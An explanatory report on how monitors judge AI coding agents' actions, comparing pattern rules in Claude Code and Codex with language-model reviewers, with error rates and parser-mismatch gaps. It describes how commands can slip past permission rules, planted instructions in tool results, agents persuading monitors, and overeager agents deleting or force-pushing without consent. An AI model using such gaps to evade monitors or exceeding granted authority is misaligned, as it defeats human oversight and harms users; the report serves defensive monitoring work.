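# How reliably a monitor can tell what an AI agent is doing from its text

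## How an agent's text becomes an action, and what a monitor reads

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer system in a loop of steps. It can edit files, query databases, send email and change reservations. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the operation and returns the result. Because some operations cause irreversible damage, many developers add a monitor, a program that judges an agent's action and allows, blocks or flags it (the literature also uses "guard" and "guardrail").

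Many monitors decide by reading text, and how hard that text is to interpret depends on how the agent writes its actions. Some actions are free text, such as prose, a shell command, or program code, which has no fixed fields. Others are typed actions, which are tool calls with a named operation and named fields, each of a declared type.

### One step of an agent

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' daily work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It counts one call to the language model, plus any tool calls that result, as one step. Each user request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, so a monitor that checks every action makes most of its checks while the user isn't typing.

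A step begins when the harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model emits tokens, integers that stand for short pieces of text, and software converts them to text. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), that text is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it is a request, a program has to work out which operation the agent is about to perform, on what, and with which values, a task called action extraction. The monitor then gives its verdict. If it allows the operation, the harness runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt for the next model call. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything itself, so a monitor can always step in between the text and the action.

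Designs differ on whether the monitor reads the agent's output before or after software extracts the tool call. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent generates a plan and an action, and the monitor receives both along with the history and the tool list. It answers "proceed", "update" or "refuse". The algorithm parses the action into a tool and its arguments only if the answer is "proceed", then runs it and adds the result to the history. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the reverse order, in which the developer attaches a check to a particular tool and the check examines arguments that software has already extracted. In its example, a `cancel_order` tool has one integer field, and the run pauses until a person or a policy approves the cancellation.

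The order matters because a monitor placed before extraction must parse the agent's text itself. The monitor and the program that runs the text can then interpret the same string differently, which is called a parser mismatch.

### One action in five forms

Suppose a hotel's support agent is about to cancel booking 4127. It might write any of the following.

| Form | The cancellation in that form |
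|---|---|
| Sentence | I'll cancel booking 4127 for the guest now. |
| Labelled block | `Thought: The guest wants to cancel.` `Action: cancel_booking` `Action Input: 4127` |
| Typed call in JSON | `{"name": "cancel_booking", "arguments": {"booking_id": 4127}}` |
| Python | `cancel_booking(booking_id=4127)` |
| Shell command | `cancel-booking --booking-id 4127` |

All five have the same effect if the harness carries them out. They differ in surface form, which is how an action is written. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests monitors on this difference by rewriting recorded agent steps as Python, shell commands and prose while keeping the action the same.

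A monitor reading the sentence must first decide whether the agent is taking an action at all. The words could be a plan, a promise, or a description of something the agent has already done. The monitor must then identify the operation, since "cancel" might apply to the room, the payment or the breakfast, and the sentence doesn't name a tool. Four of the eleven monitors that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested accept only a parsed record of the tool and its arguments, and reject prose without judging it.

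The labels in the labelled block show a monitor where to look. The monitor has to find them, extract the text after each one, and decide how much weight to give the "Thought" line. That line is the agent's rationale, its own explanation of the action, and may be inaccurate. The input is still a bare string, so the agent could just as easily have written "the Tuesday booking".

In JSON, a text format of named fields and values, the operation and the booking number each have their own field, so the monitor doesn't have to search for them. A schema, which is a machine-readable declaration of the fields, their types and their permitted values, can require `booking_id` to be an integer. An ordinary comparison can check whether 4127 is one of the guest's own bookings. The monitor still needs another source for what `cancel_booking` does, such as whether it charges a fee or releases the room at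 once.

The Python line is just as plain here because it stands alone with its value written out. In a longer script, the booking number might be a variable set ten lines earlier or a value read from a file, and the call might sit inside a loop over every booking in the hotel. A monitor then has to trace values through the program, and some of those values do not exist until the program runs. To read the shell command, the monitor must split the string into words the way the shell will, identify the program and know its options. One line can also start several programs. The shell command doesn't preserve types either, so 4127 is four characters of text until the program that receives it treats it as a number.

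### From prose to typed calls, and back to strings

Early agents wrote their actions into running text. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a language model a few worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate, and the model continued the pattern. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model had three actions: `search[entity]` fetched the opening of a page, `lookup[string]` found the next sentence containing a string, and `finish[answer]` ended the task. The paper expands the agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought belongs to L and changes nothing in the outside world. Because the model wrote thoughts and actions in one stream, the harness had to tell them apart.

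The agent library LangChain has a parser for this style that uses a regular expression, a pattern describing the text to search for. The text between "Action:" and "Action Input:" becomes the tool name, and everything after the second label becomes the input, minus surrounding spaces and quotation marks. If a label is missing, the parser raises an error and returns a message about the format to the model. An agent that left out a label would therefore not cancel a booking, even if it had written in its thought that it would. The parser also raises an error when the text contains both an action and a final answer, because it cannot determine which of them the output should count as.

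OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) introduced an alternative. Developers describe their functions in JSON Schema, a standard notation, and OpenAI had fine-tuned its models to respond with matching JSON. In a blog note on the announcement, Simon Willison fairly described this as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The loop stayed the same, but JSON fields replaced the text labels. The models still broke the format fairly often, so OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) added constrained decoding, which excludes every next token that would violate the schema. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a new model under this constraint matched the schema every time, while a model from the 2023 release matched it less than 40% of the time. OpenAI warned that the values inside could still be wrong, so a valid call can still cancel the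 wrong booking.

A model generates a tool call as text, which software must parse before the call can run. This is true even of the typed calls that Anthropic now recommends to developers who would otherwise write a regular expression to recover a decision from a model's output. The parsing is usually done by the serving software, which runs the model and passes its output to the harness. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling & Reasoning Parsing* describes software that takes the tool-call markup out of raw output and presents it as structured fields. According to *Tool Calling*, the documentation for the widely used open-source server vLLM, the default for models that choose their own tools is to let the model generate freely and then apply a parser specific to its model family. Some families write JSON, others a Python list or tagged text, and the arguments may be malformed. When a model is served this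 way, the structured record that a monitor receives has already been extracted from the model's text, and that extraction can fail.

Coding agents went back to strings. Their harnesses offer a general tool that runs any shell command or code, and much of the work goes through it. In the record that Zhu and colleagues collected, running commands was the most common tool call in both Claude Code and Codex, and for Codex it made up about 184,000 of the 253,000 calls with complete timings. Shell use made up a smaller share, 37.4%, in *AgentLogs* (2026), which covers 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, nearly all of them from GitHub's own Copilot agent. File operations such as viewing and editing made up 39.9%. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on game programming, reports shell shares of 37% and 46% for two models running in Claude Code and 92% and 97% for two others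 in Codex. The models differ as well as the harnesses, so the harness may not explain the whole gap, but shell use clearly makes up more of the actions in some products than in others.

Convenience explains part of the return. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which compares tool interfaces for office tasks, found that agents given Bash, a common shell, needed fewer calls than agents given only typed tools, with similar success per call. One Bash command can bundle many repeated operations.

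A shell tool is formally a typed action. The declaration of Codex's shell tool, which Bolin prints, has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. It does not turn on strict schema enforcement, and in Bolin's example the command field, declared as an array, holds a single string. In the hotel example, the operation would be `shell` and the command field would contain `cancel-booking --booking-id 4127`. A monitor that checked only the operation's name and the types of its fields could tell that the agent wants to run a command, but not that the command cancels a booking. Studies of agents face the same problem. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, had to guess the category of each Codex action from the first program named in the command, and it warns readers about comparisons that depend on the guess. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) also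 concludes that shell use can be understood only by looking at the commands being run.

### Misreading and misjudging

A monitor can make two kinds of error, which need different fixes. It can misread an action, getting the operation, target or values wrong. For example, it might classify a command that searches a log file for the word "cancel" as a cancellation. It can also misjudge an action it has read correctly, as when it identifies that the agent will cancel booking 4127 and allows it, although the guest asked only for a later arrival.

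A better parser or a stricter format can fix misreading but not misjudging, because the missing fact is not in the action. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the harm lies in the relation between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted, and that this relation is absent from the text given to the model. This seems too strong when the text includes the request, since "please cancel 4127" grants authority in plain words. The claim fits better when the question is whether the person writing is the guest who made the booking, or whether the hotel lets an agent waive the fee.

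The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Either kind of failure can raise either rate. The table gives both rates, before any rewriting, for five of the monitors that Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran on two sets of agent steps. In AgentDojo, the danger comes from instructions that an outsider planted in material the agent reads, while in AgentHarm it comes from the user's own malicious request.

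| Monitor | AgentDojo: false negatives | AgentDojo: false positives | AgentHarm: false negatives | AgentHarm: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 1% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 11% | 28% |
| TS-Guard | 12% | 8% | 2% | 48% |
| AgentDoG | 0% | 63% | 8% | 88% |
| Safiron | 69% | 16% | 90% | 8% |

Gemini and Claude are general models instructed to act as monitors; the other three are specialised. AgentDoG and Safiron were at a disadvantage because their developers built them to judge whole runs or plans, not single steps. AgentDoG's results still show why one rate means little without the other. It missed almost nothing on AgentDojo, but it blocked well over half of the harmless actions. Gemini's misses rose from 2% on one set to 17% on the other, although every action in both was a labelled block with JSON arguments, which is about as easy to read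 as an action gets. Most of that increase is therefore probably due to misjudging rather than misreading.

Sessions in the record of Zhu and colleagues averaged 101 tool calls, so a monitor with an 8% false-positive rate would wrongly block about eight actions per session if that rate carried over to ordinary coding. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the same monitor would raise roughly 80 false alarms for each dangerous action.

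There are four main views on what a monitor should rely on. The first is to match patterns, with rules that trigger when the text fits a written pattern, such as a command's opening words. The second is to have a language model or trained classifier read the text and give the verdict. The third is to require typed actions, so that little is left to interpret. The fourth is to check effects instead of text, for example with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a process can read, write or reach. Supporters of these views disagree about how often extraction fails on an agent's ordinary output, whether an agent's words match its actions, and whether a verdict stays the same when someone rewrites or disguises the action. They also disagree about the drawbacks of typed actions and what those actions still leave as text.

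## The case for matching patterns in the text

A pattern rule gives the same verdict on the same text every time, runs in a fraction of a millisecond and costs almost nothing. An auditor can read it. Persuasive wording doesn't affect it, because it only checks whether the text matches a pattern. Anthropic says that Claude Code's permission rules are enforced by the program, not the model, so instructions in a prompt can change what the agent attempts but not what the rules allow. If a web page convinces the agent that the user wants the code published, a rule that denies `git push` still blocks that command.

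Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured monitors' speed and accuracy on 549 shell commands, 220 of them dangerous and 329 harmless. They also built their own monitor, CARE, which can run with or without a language model. The table shows five of the monitors they compared.

| Monitor | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
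| OpenClaw4Layer, a rule-based pipeline | 57% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 76% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| A language model as judge | 67% | 11% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 82% | 46% | 17 ms |

The regular expressions blocked nothing harmless and ran more than 4,000 times faster than the language-model judge. False alarms matter more when an agent works through several steps. On harmless tasks with up to five turns each, an agent finished 65% with no monitor, 64% with the regular expressions and 58% with the judge. The judge blocked 176 commands during these tasks, compared with five for the regular expressions.

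A short list of patterns catches stock phrases. On 123 published exploit snippets, which tend to reuse the same few destructive idioms, a list of 22 patterns had the best F1 score (which combines detection with precision) of the twelve methods compared. But when Liu and colleagues had a model write 600 commands from harmful instructions, 74.8% ran successfully with no monitor and 72.7% still did with the patterns in place. A list this short is a simple way to stop a few well-known commands, but it is poor at detecting dangerous commands in general.

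Longer rule systems do better, but mostly because of checks other than pattern matching. CARE without its language model parses the command, looks up the program in a hand-built list of what programs do, checks which files the command touches, and compares the text with 139 patterns. Removing the list of programs lowered detection from 76% to 42%, while removing the patterns lowered it only to 61%. The wider coverage also leads this version of CARE to block more harmless commands. On three further test sets, whose harmless commands included some with dangerous-looking words, it blocked between 9% and 16% of the harmless commands, while the 22 expressions blocked at most 2%.

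Written patterns are also easy to audit, a benefit that none of these percentages measure. OpenAI (2026) published two of the rules it uses for its own staff's coding agents. One allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed code changes on GitHub, and includes a written justification that this access is read-only. A security team can check that rule in a few seconds and argue about it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) links every pattern in its blocklist to a type of past incident, so a reviewer can see why each one is there. For example, it links a pattern against downloading a script and immediately running it to the 2021 breach of Codecov, a code-testing service.

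Product makers have been moving this way. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and compared eight of them with versions from a quarter earlier. They found that policy on agent behavior was moving from prompts into configuration. They also list "syntax-aware command permissioning", in which the harness works out a command's structure before applying any rule, among the design patterns that recur across the products. Claude Code and Codex both do this.

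### How Claude Code applies its rules

A Claude Code rule names a tool and, in parentheses, the text to match, as in `Bash(npm test *)`. Claude Code checks the user's deny list first, then the ask list, then the allow list, and the first match decides. A narrow rule therefore does not override a broad one in an earlier list. If `Bash(aws *)` is on the deny list, adding `Bash(aws s3 ls)` to the allow list has no effect.

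The asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so its position determines how much a rule permits. `Bash(git log *)` covers only commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` covers any git command. A space before the asterisk also matters. `Bash(ls*)` matches `lsof`, a different program, but `Bash(ls *)` does not. Claude Code warns users at startup about an allow rule whose asterisk comes before the word that determines what the program does, as in `Bash(git * main)`.

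Claude Code splits a line of shell at operators such as `&&`, `|` and `;`, and runs it without asking only if every part has permission. A part can get permission from an allow rule or from a built-in set of read-only commands, which includes `ls`, `grep` and the forms of git that only display information. A deny or ask rule applies to the whole line if it matches any part, even one inside a loop or a nested command.

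Claude Code also removes certain wrappers, which are programs that run another command under some condition. For example, a rule for `npm test` matches `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the tests with a thirty-second limit, because Claude Code discards `timeout 30` first. It does not remove tools that run a command inside a separate development environment, such as `docker exec`. Anthropic advises users to include the inner command in rules for these tools, since a rule with only the tool's name and an asterisk would allow any command inside the environment.

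Allow and deny rules similarly differ in how they treat variable settings at the start of a line. When matching a command, an allow rule skips a setting only if the variable is on a list of safe ones, while a deny rule skips any setting. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains that, in general, one reading of a command cannot serve both kinds of rule, because approval needs an exact reading and refusal has to catch whatever might be dangerous.

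When Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. If the user approves a compound command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five, rather than one rule for the whole line. Those parts can later run in other combinations.

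### How Codex applies its rules

Codex compares lists of arguments instead of strings. When a program starts, the operating system gives it an argument list, which contains the program's name and then each argument as a separate item. In OpenAI's *Rules*, the pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches any list that begins with those three items. A position can also hold alternatives, such as `["view", "list"]`. The list shows where each argument ends, so a file name that contains a space remains one item.

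Each Codex rule can allow a command, prompt the user or forbid the command. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision. Claude Code gets the same result in practice by checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Unlike an allow rule in Claude Code, a Codex allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a command that matches no rule may still run inside the sandbox.

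Rule writers can attach examples that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. This is useful because someone reading a rule quickly could easily miss what it fails to match. In OpenAI's example, the pattern above matches `gh pr view 7888` but not the same request with the `--repo` option between `pr` and `view`, because the pattern has to fit the start of the list exactly.

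Argument lists lose their advantage when the agent sends a script to a shell. The list then consists of `bash`, the option `-lc`, and one string containing the whole script. Codex splits that string into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection to a file, a nested command, or control flow such as a loop, Codex applies the rules to the original list as a single `bash` command.

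### One command through both systems

The command `git status && npm test` lists the files changed in a project and then runs its tests. Suppose a developer has allowed `npm test` in Claude Code, and both `git status` and `npm test` in Codex.

Claude Code splits the line at `&&`. `git status` is in the built-in read-only set and `npm test` matches the developer's rule, so the line runs without a prompt. Codex receives `["bash", "-lc", "git status && npm test"]`. The script contains only plain words and one accepted operator, so Codex splits it into `["git", "status"]` and `["npm", "test"]`. Both lists match allow rules, and the line runs outside the sandbox.

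If the agent also saves the test output by writing `git status && npm test > results.txt`, Claude Code still approves the two commands, but it checks `results.txt` separately against the rules for editing files. Codex doesn't split this line into separate commands, because it contains a redirection. The list it compares with the rules begins with `bash`, so neither the `git` rule nor the `npm` rule applies, and the developer's permissions no longer allow the line to run outside the sandbox.

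Claude Code's parser handles more of the shell language than Codex's, so it can approve more of what agents write but has more chances to get something wrong. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a July 2026 draft for the permission system of GitHub's Copilot SDK, describes a third approach, in which the parser extracts only the names of the commands in a line. If the parser finds none, the system denies the request unless the user has approved that exact text.

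### When the text isn't the command that runs

Parser mismatch is the main technical objection to all of these systems. A shell rewrites a line before it starts any program. It replaces each variable with its value, each wildcard with the names of matching files, and each nested command with that command's output. In the hotel example, an agent might write `cancel-booking --booking-id $ID`. The monitor receives the characters `$ID` instead of the booking number, so it can't check the number against a rule that limits cancellations to booking 4127.

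Wildcards cause the same problem less obviously. `wc -l src/*.py` counts the lines in a folder of Python files, and the shell fills in the file names when the command runs. Claude Code allows this line without a prompt because every option of `wc` only reads. If a program has options that write or delete, Claude Code asks the user before running a line with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could fill in a file name that the program reads as an option.

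Even without any substitution, the monitor and the shell may read the same command differently, because they use separate parsers and shell grammar is intricate. GitHub describes its parser as a lightweight recogniser, not a full shell parser. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the permission checks of eight production coding agents with what Bash then did, and found 17 root causes of approved commands breaking the policy they had been checked against.

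A monitor can avoid most of this by approving only text with a single possible reading, which is why Codex restricts commands to plain words and four operators. With no variables, wildcards or nested commands, the shell has nothing to substitute, so the program receives the same words that the monitor checks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says that a command may run without the user's approval only if the monitor interprets every character exactly as every supported shell would. Anything else must go to the user. The paper adds that its own harness does not yet meet this requirement, which suggests that the requirement is hard to meet even for people who set out to do so.

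Li proposes to remove the second reading. A checker accepts only commands in a strict subset of Bash, translates each command once into a typed plan, and starts the approved programs directly, without a shell. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds. Agents built on frontier models completed all 36 standard development tasks, and agents overall completed 74 of 100. Weaker models may account for many of the 26 failures, but the frontier results show that a capable agent can do ordinary development work within a small subset of the language.

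Even an exact reading of a command can leave it unclear what the program will do. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* sets four conditions that even a command that only displays a project's status must meet before it counts as read-only. The conditions cover things the command's text may not show, such as where the version-control tool finds its folder and its configuration. If they aren't met, a repository can make a supposedly read-only command start a program.

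### What strictness costs in prompts

A strict subset works smoothly only if agents write within it, and often they don't. In *fix(core) Filter non-matching prefix rules*, a change to Codex's source code, Hurd (2026) notes that GPT-5.3-Codex "really likes to write complicated shell scripts". The model would also suggest a rule to go with its script, but the rule often would not have approved the script, so users could accept the suggestion and face the same question again. Hurd's change hides suggestions that would not fully approve the command on screen, which makes the prompt clearer but leaves the scripts outside the subset.

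In *Stop asking me* (2026), a Claude Code user describes writing more than 80 narrow patterns and spending a week on their colons, spaces and wildcards. The permission prompts continued because the agent kept producing compound commands, such as one that changed directory, fetched updates and listed the new entries. In April the user gave up and replaced the patterns with a broad allowance. This is one person's experience, and the prompts may not all have come from badly written patterns. Claude Code now asks before running a command that changes directory and then runs git, even if both parts are read-only, because git can run scripts stored in the new directory.

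Strict parsing is safe because it falls back on asking the user, but this fallback becomes less reliable the more it is used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure does not show that users approve dangerous ones at the same rate. But a developer who sees dozens of prompts a day learns that the answer is nearly always yes.

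Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user who accepts it approves everything in the script. The text of the prompt doesn't contain the facts that a user or a pattern rule would need to judge the command.

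### Naming a command without running it

Pattern rules also raise false alarms when text contains a command that the agent isn't running. For example, an agent might add a line to a project's notes warning colleagues never to run `git push --force`. A rule that searches the whole string for that phrase will block the note, even though writing it doesn't push anything. The same can happen with documentation, test files and records of earlier blocked actions, all of which coding agents write a lot.

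*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports such errors from a check of 66,192 skills, which are packages of instructions that agents can load. In one case, a command only wrote a new file, but the checker classified it as destructive because a pattern matched the text going into the file. A more basic error was that the checker treated some code blocks as shell scripts because their language labels were also the names of commands. Ten common labels, including `python`, `git` and `make`, caused this error, and correcting it moved 110,319 blocks out of the shell category.

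Makers can reduce these errors by matching a phrase only where a command would start. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code runs a script, called a hook, before an action. The script searches the command's text for `rm -rf` and denies the command if it finds the phrase. Alone, this search would also block a command that writes a note about `rm -rf`. But Claude Code runs the script only if the command matches the rule `Bash(rm *)`, so a command that merely prints the phrase should not reach the script.

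*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* lists a command's name inside a quoted document as a problem it has not solved. A monitor can't simply ignore quoted text, because the same words are data if the program that receives them prints them and code if that program is an interpreter. To tell whether a command is being mentioned or used, the monitor has to account for what the receiving program does with its input.

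Liu and colleagues saw few of these false alarms, measuring a false-positive rate close to zero for the 22 expressions. Their harmless commands were mostly one-line jobs such as finding files or searching logs. An agent that mostly writes security documentation would probably trigger the same rules more often.

### What makers warn about and what users write

Anthropic calls Bash patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is an allow rule meant to limit `curl`, a program that fetches web addresses, to GitHub. The rule stops matching if an option comes before the address, or if the address begins with `https` where the rule has `http`. If an allow rule fails to match, the user has to answer a prompt. A missed match on a deny rule is more serious, because the command is then checked against the remaining rules as though it were not forbidden.

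For this reason, Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The same program started in another form may not match, even if no one is trying to disguise it. For limits that don't depend on the text, Anthropic refers users to its sandbox. GitHub likewise forbids developers to treat its parser's output as proof that a command is safe. These warnings are compatible with using rules to let routine commands through quickly and stop an agent's ordinary mistakes, but not with relying on rules alone against an agent, or an outsider steering it, that is trying to get past them.

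Even the modest version depends on people writing narrow rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a Bash allow rule, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for an interpreter, such as `Bash(python:*)`. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing everything. The Python rule, for example, checks only that the command begins with `python`, and a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs.

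Anthropic's wording doesn't make fully clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule had written a broad one; in the second, about half had. Anthropic also published the numbers while arguing for auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of most prompts, so it had a reason to stress the failings of rules. On either reading, though, a large share of the rules in use were too broad to give the protection claimed for patterns. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on because they would let commands skip the language model's review.

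## The case for a language model as the reader

Auto mode's reviewer is a model-based monitor, meaning that its verdict comes from a language model or a trained classifier. Someone who writes a pattern rule has to anticipate the text of a command, but a language model has learned from its training data what many commands do. It can therefore judge commands that no rule covers, whether they are in shell, in Python or calls to an unfamiliar tool. It can also follow an operation that an agent spreads over several steps and compare the result with what the user asked for.

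Strong language models can evidently detect commands that delete data without being given a list of them, which suggests that they do more than match familiar words. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested small "decision models", which return a probability for each question instead of writing text. The models judged 1,108 synthetic tool calls against rules such as one about permanently deleting data, and each rule came with examples. The ten strongest models detected between 97% and 98.6% of the hazards, and their scores changed by at most half a point when Beno replaced the command names in the examples with general descriptions. Six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points. Ordinary words such as "push" stayed in the examples, so the test doesn't rule out word matching altogether.

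Unfamiliar tools are a harder test of the same ability. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared a prompted language model with keyword matching and two other simpler methods at labelling what tools do. On 100 tools not used to refine its instructions, the model's labels matched people's exactly for 69% and agreed on the main action for 90%. Keyword matching relied on single verbs and missed consequences that become clear only from a tool's description and schema together.

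Comparing an action with the request seems to need a capable model. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), models had to separate calls that the user requested from calls that an outsider's planted text caused. GPT-5 and Claude did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00. The older GPT-4o could not tell the two apart unless it was also given the planted text.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

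Most of what the agent does in auto mode never reaches the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and any command that one of the user's narrower rules permits. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them with version control. The monitor receives everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine. According to the current documentation, *Permission modes*, the monitor also receives writes to protected files inside the project, such as those that configure git or run when a shell starts.

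The monitor works in two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only that final instruction differs between the stages, so the server can reuse most of the processing from the first stage.

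The prompt instructs the monitor to judge an action by its real-world impact rather than its surface text. If the agent writes code to a file and then runs the file, the monitor should judge the code. It should treat commands joined by `&&` as one action. If a Python script assembles a shell command, the monitor should work out what that command is.

The method works for code the agent wrote during the session, because that code is in the tool calls, but not for code that was already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't display. A monitor that reads only the command gets the same text in both cases.

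The monitor works out what an action does, then checks it against a list of things to block, a list of exceptions, and the user's intent, in that order. The March version had more than twenty block rules against actions such as sending internal data to outsiders, disabling logs and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. The exceptions included installing packages the project already declares.

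The prompt's rule on intent is that anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block that deletion because the job might belong to someone else. A hotel agent would make the same mistake if it cancelled booking 4127 because the surname looked about right.

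When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to proceed. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, and the user may never notice it.

### Keeping the agent's words out

In the March design, the monitor received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the conversation. Claude Code removed the agent's prose, including its rationale, because the agent might persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It removed tool results because outsiders can plant instructions in them. Suppose a web page contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an unknown address, and the agent follows them. The monitor never receives the page, but it receives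 the call that sends the passwords and the user's messages, which contain no such request.

Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor do worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the monitor to less of the agent's framing. With only tool calls and no user messages, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons. It also reported only the combined effect of adding the agent's messages and the tool results, so it isn't clear whether the tool results alone did any harm.

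Leaving out tool results makes some actions harder for the monitor to judge. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, a monitor without tool results can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same recorded actions with and without tool results. Even when the request spelled out whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the cancellations that broke the limit when they couldn't see tool results, and 4% when they could. No outsider had planted anything in those results, so the experiment measured the benefit of reading them but not the risk.

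Anthropic has since added some context from sources it considers safer. The monitor also receives the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and tells the monitor whether there is any. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private, since a push that is routine to a private destination can be a leak if the destination is public.

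### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the monitor, then running on its Sonnet 4.6 model, on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real, harmless tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
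|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10,000 actions reach the monitor and 50 are dangerous. With both stages, the monitor misses 8 or 9 of the dangerous actions (17%) and blocks about 40 of the 9,950 harmless ones (0.4%). The first stage alone would miss about 3 and block about 846. The second stage therefore lets through about five more dangerous actions and prevents about 800 false alarms.

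The second stage also makes a blocked action more likely to be dangerous. With both stages, about half of the blocked actions in this example are dangerous, compared with about one in nineteen with the first stage alone. But if only 5 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the full monitor would still block about 40 harmless ones, and only about one in eleven blocked actions would be dangerous.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, of which the monitor missed nine. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, so in the example the monitor might miss anywhere from 5 to 15 of the 50. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If the overeager actions that employees overlook are also harder for a model to recognize, the true miss rate is higher. The false-positive rate comes from a much larger sample, but all of it is from a single company, whose staff may not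 work like other developers.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but had misjudged whether the user consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the monitor treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix the problem but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

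According to the current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Writing "you can force-push" isn't enough, and an approval normally covers one action.

### Compared with a person

For many users, the alternative to auto mode is reviewing commands themselves, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people do this. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved,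 and in 6 it allowed one that the tester had refused.

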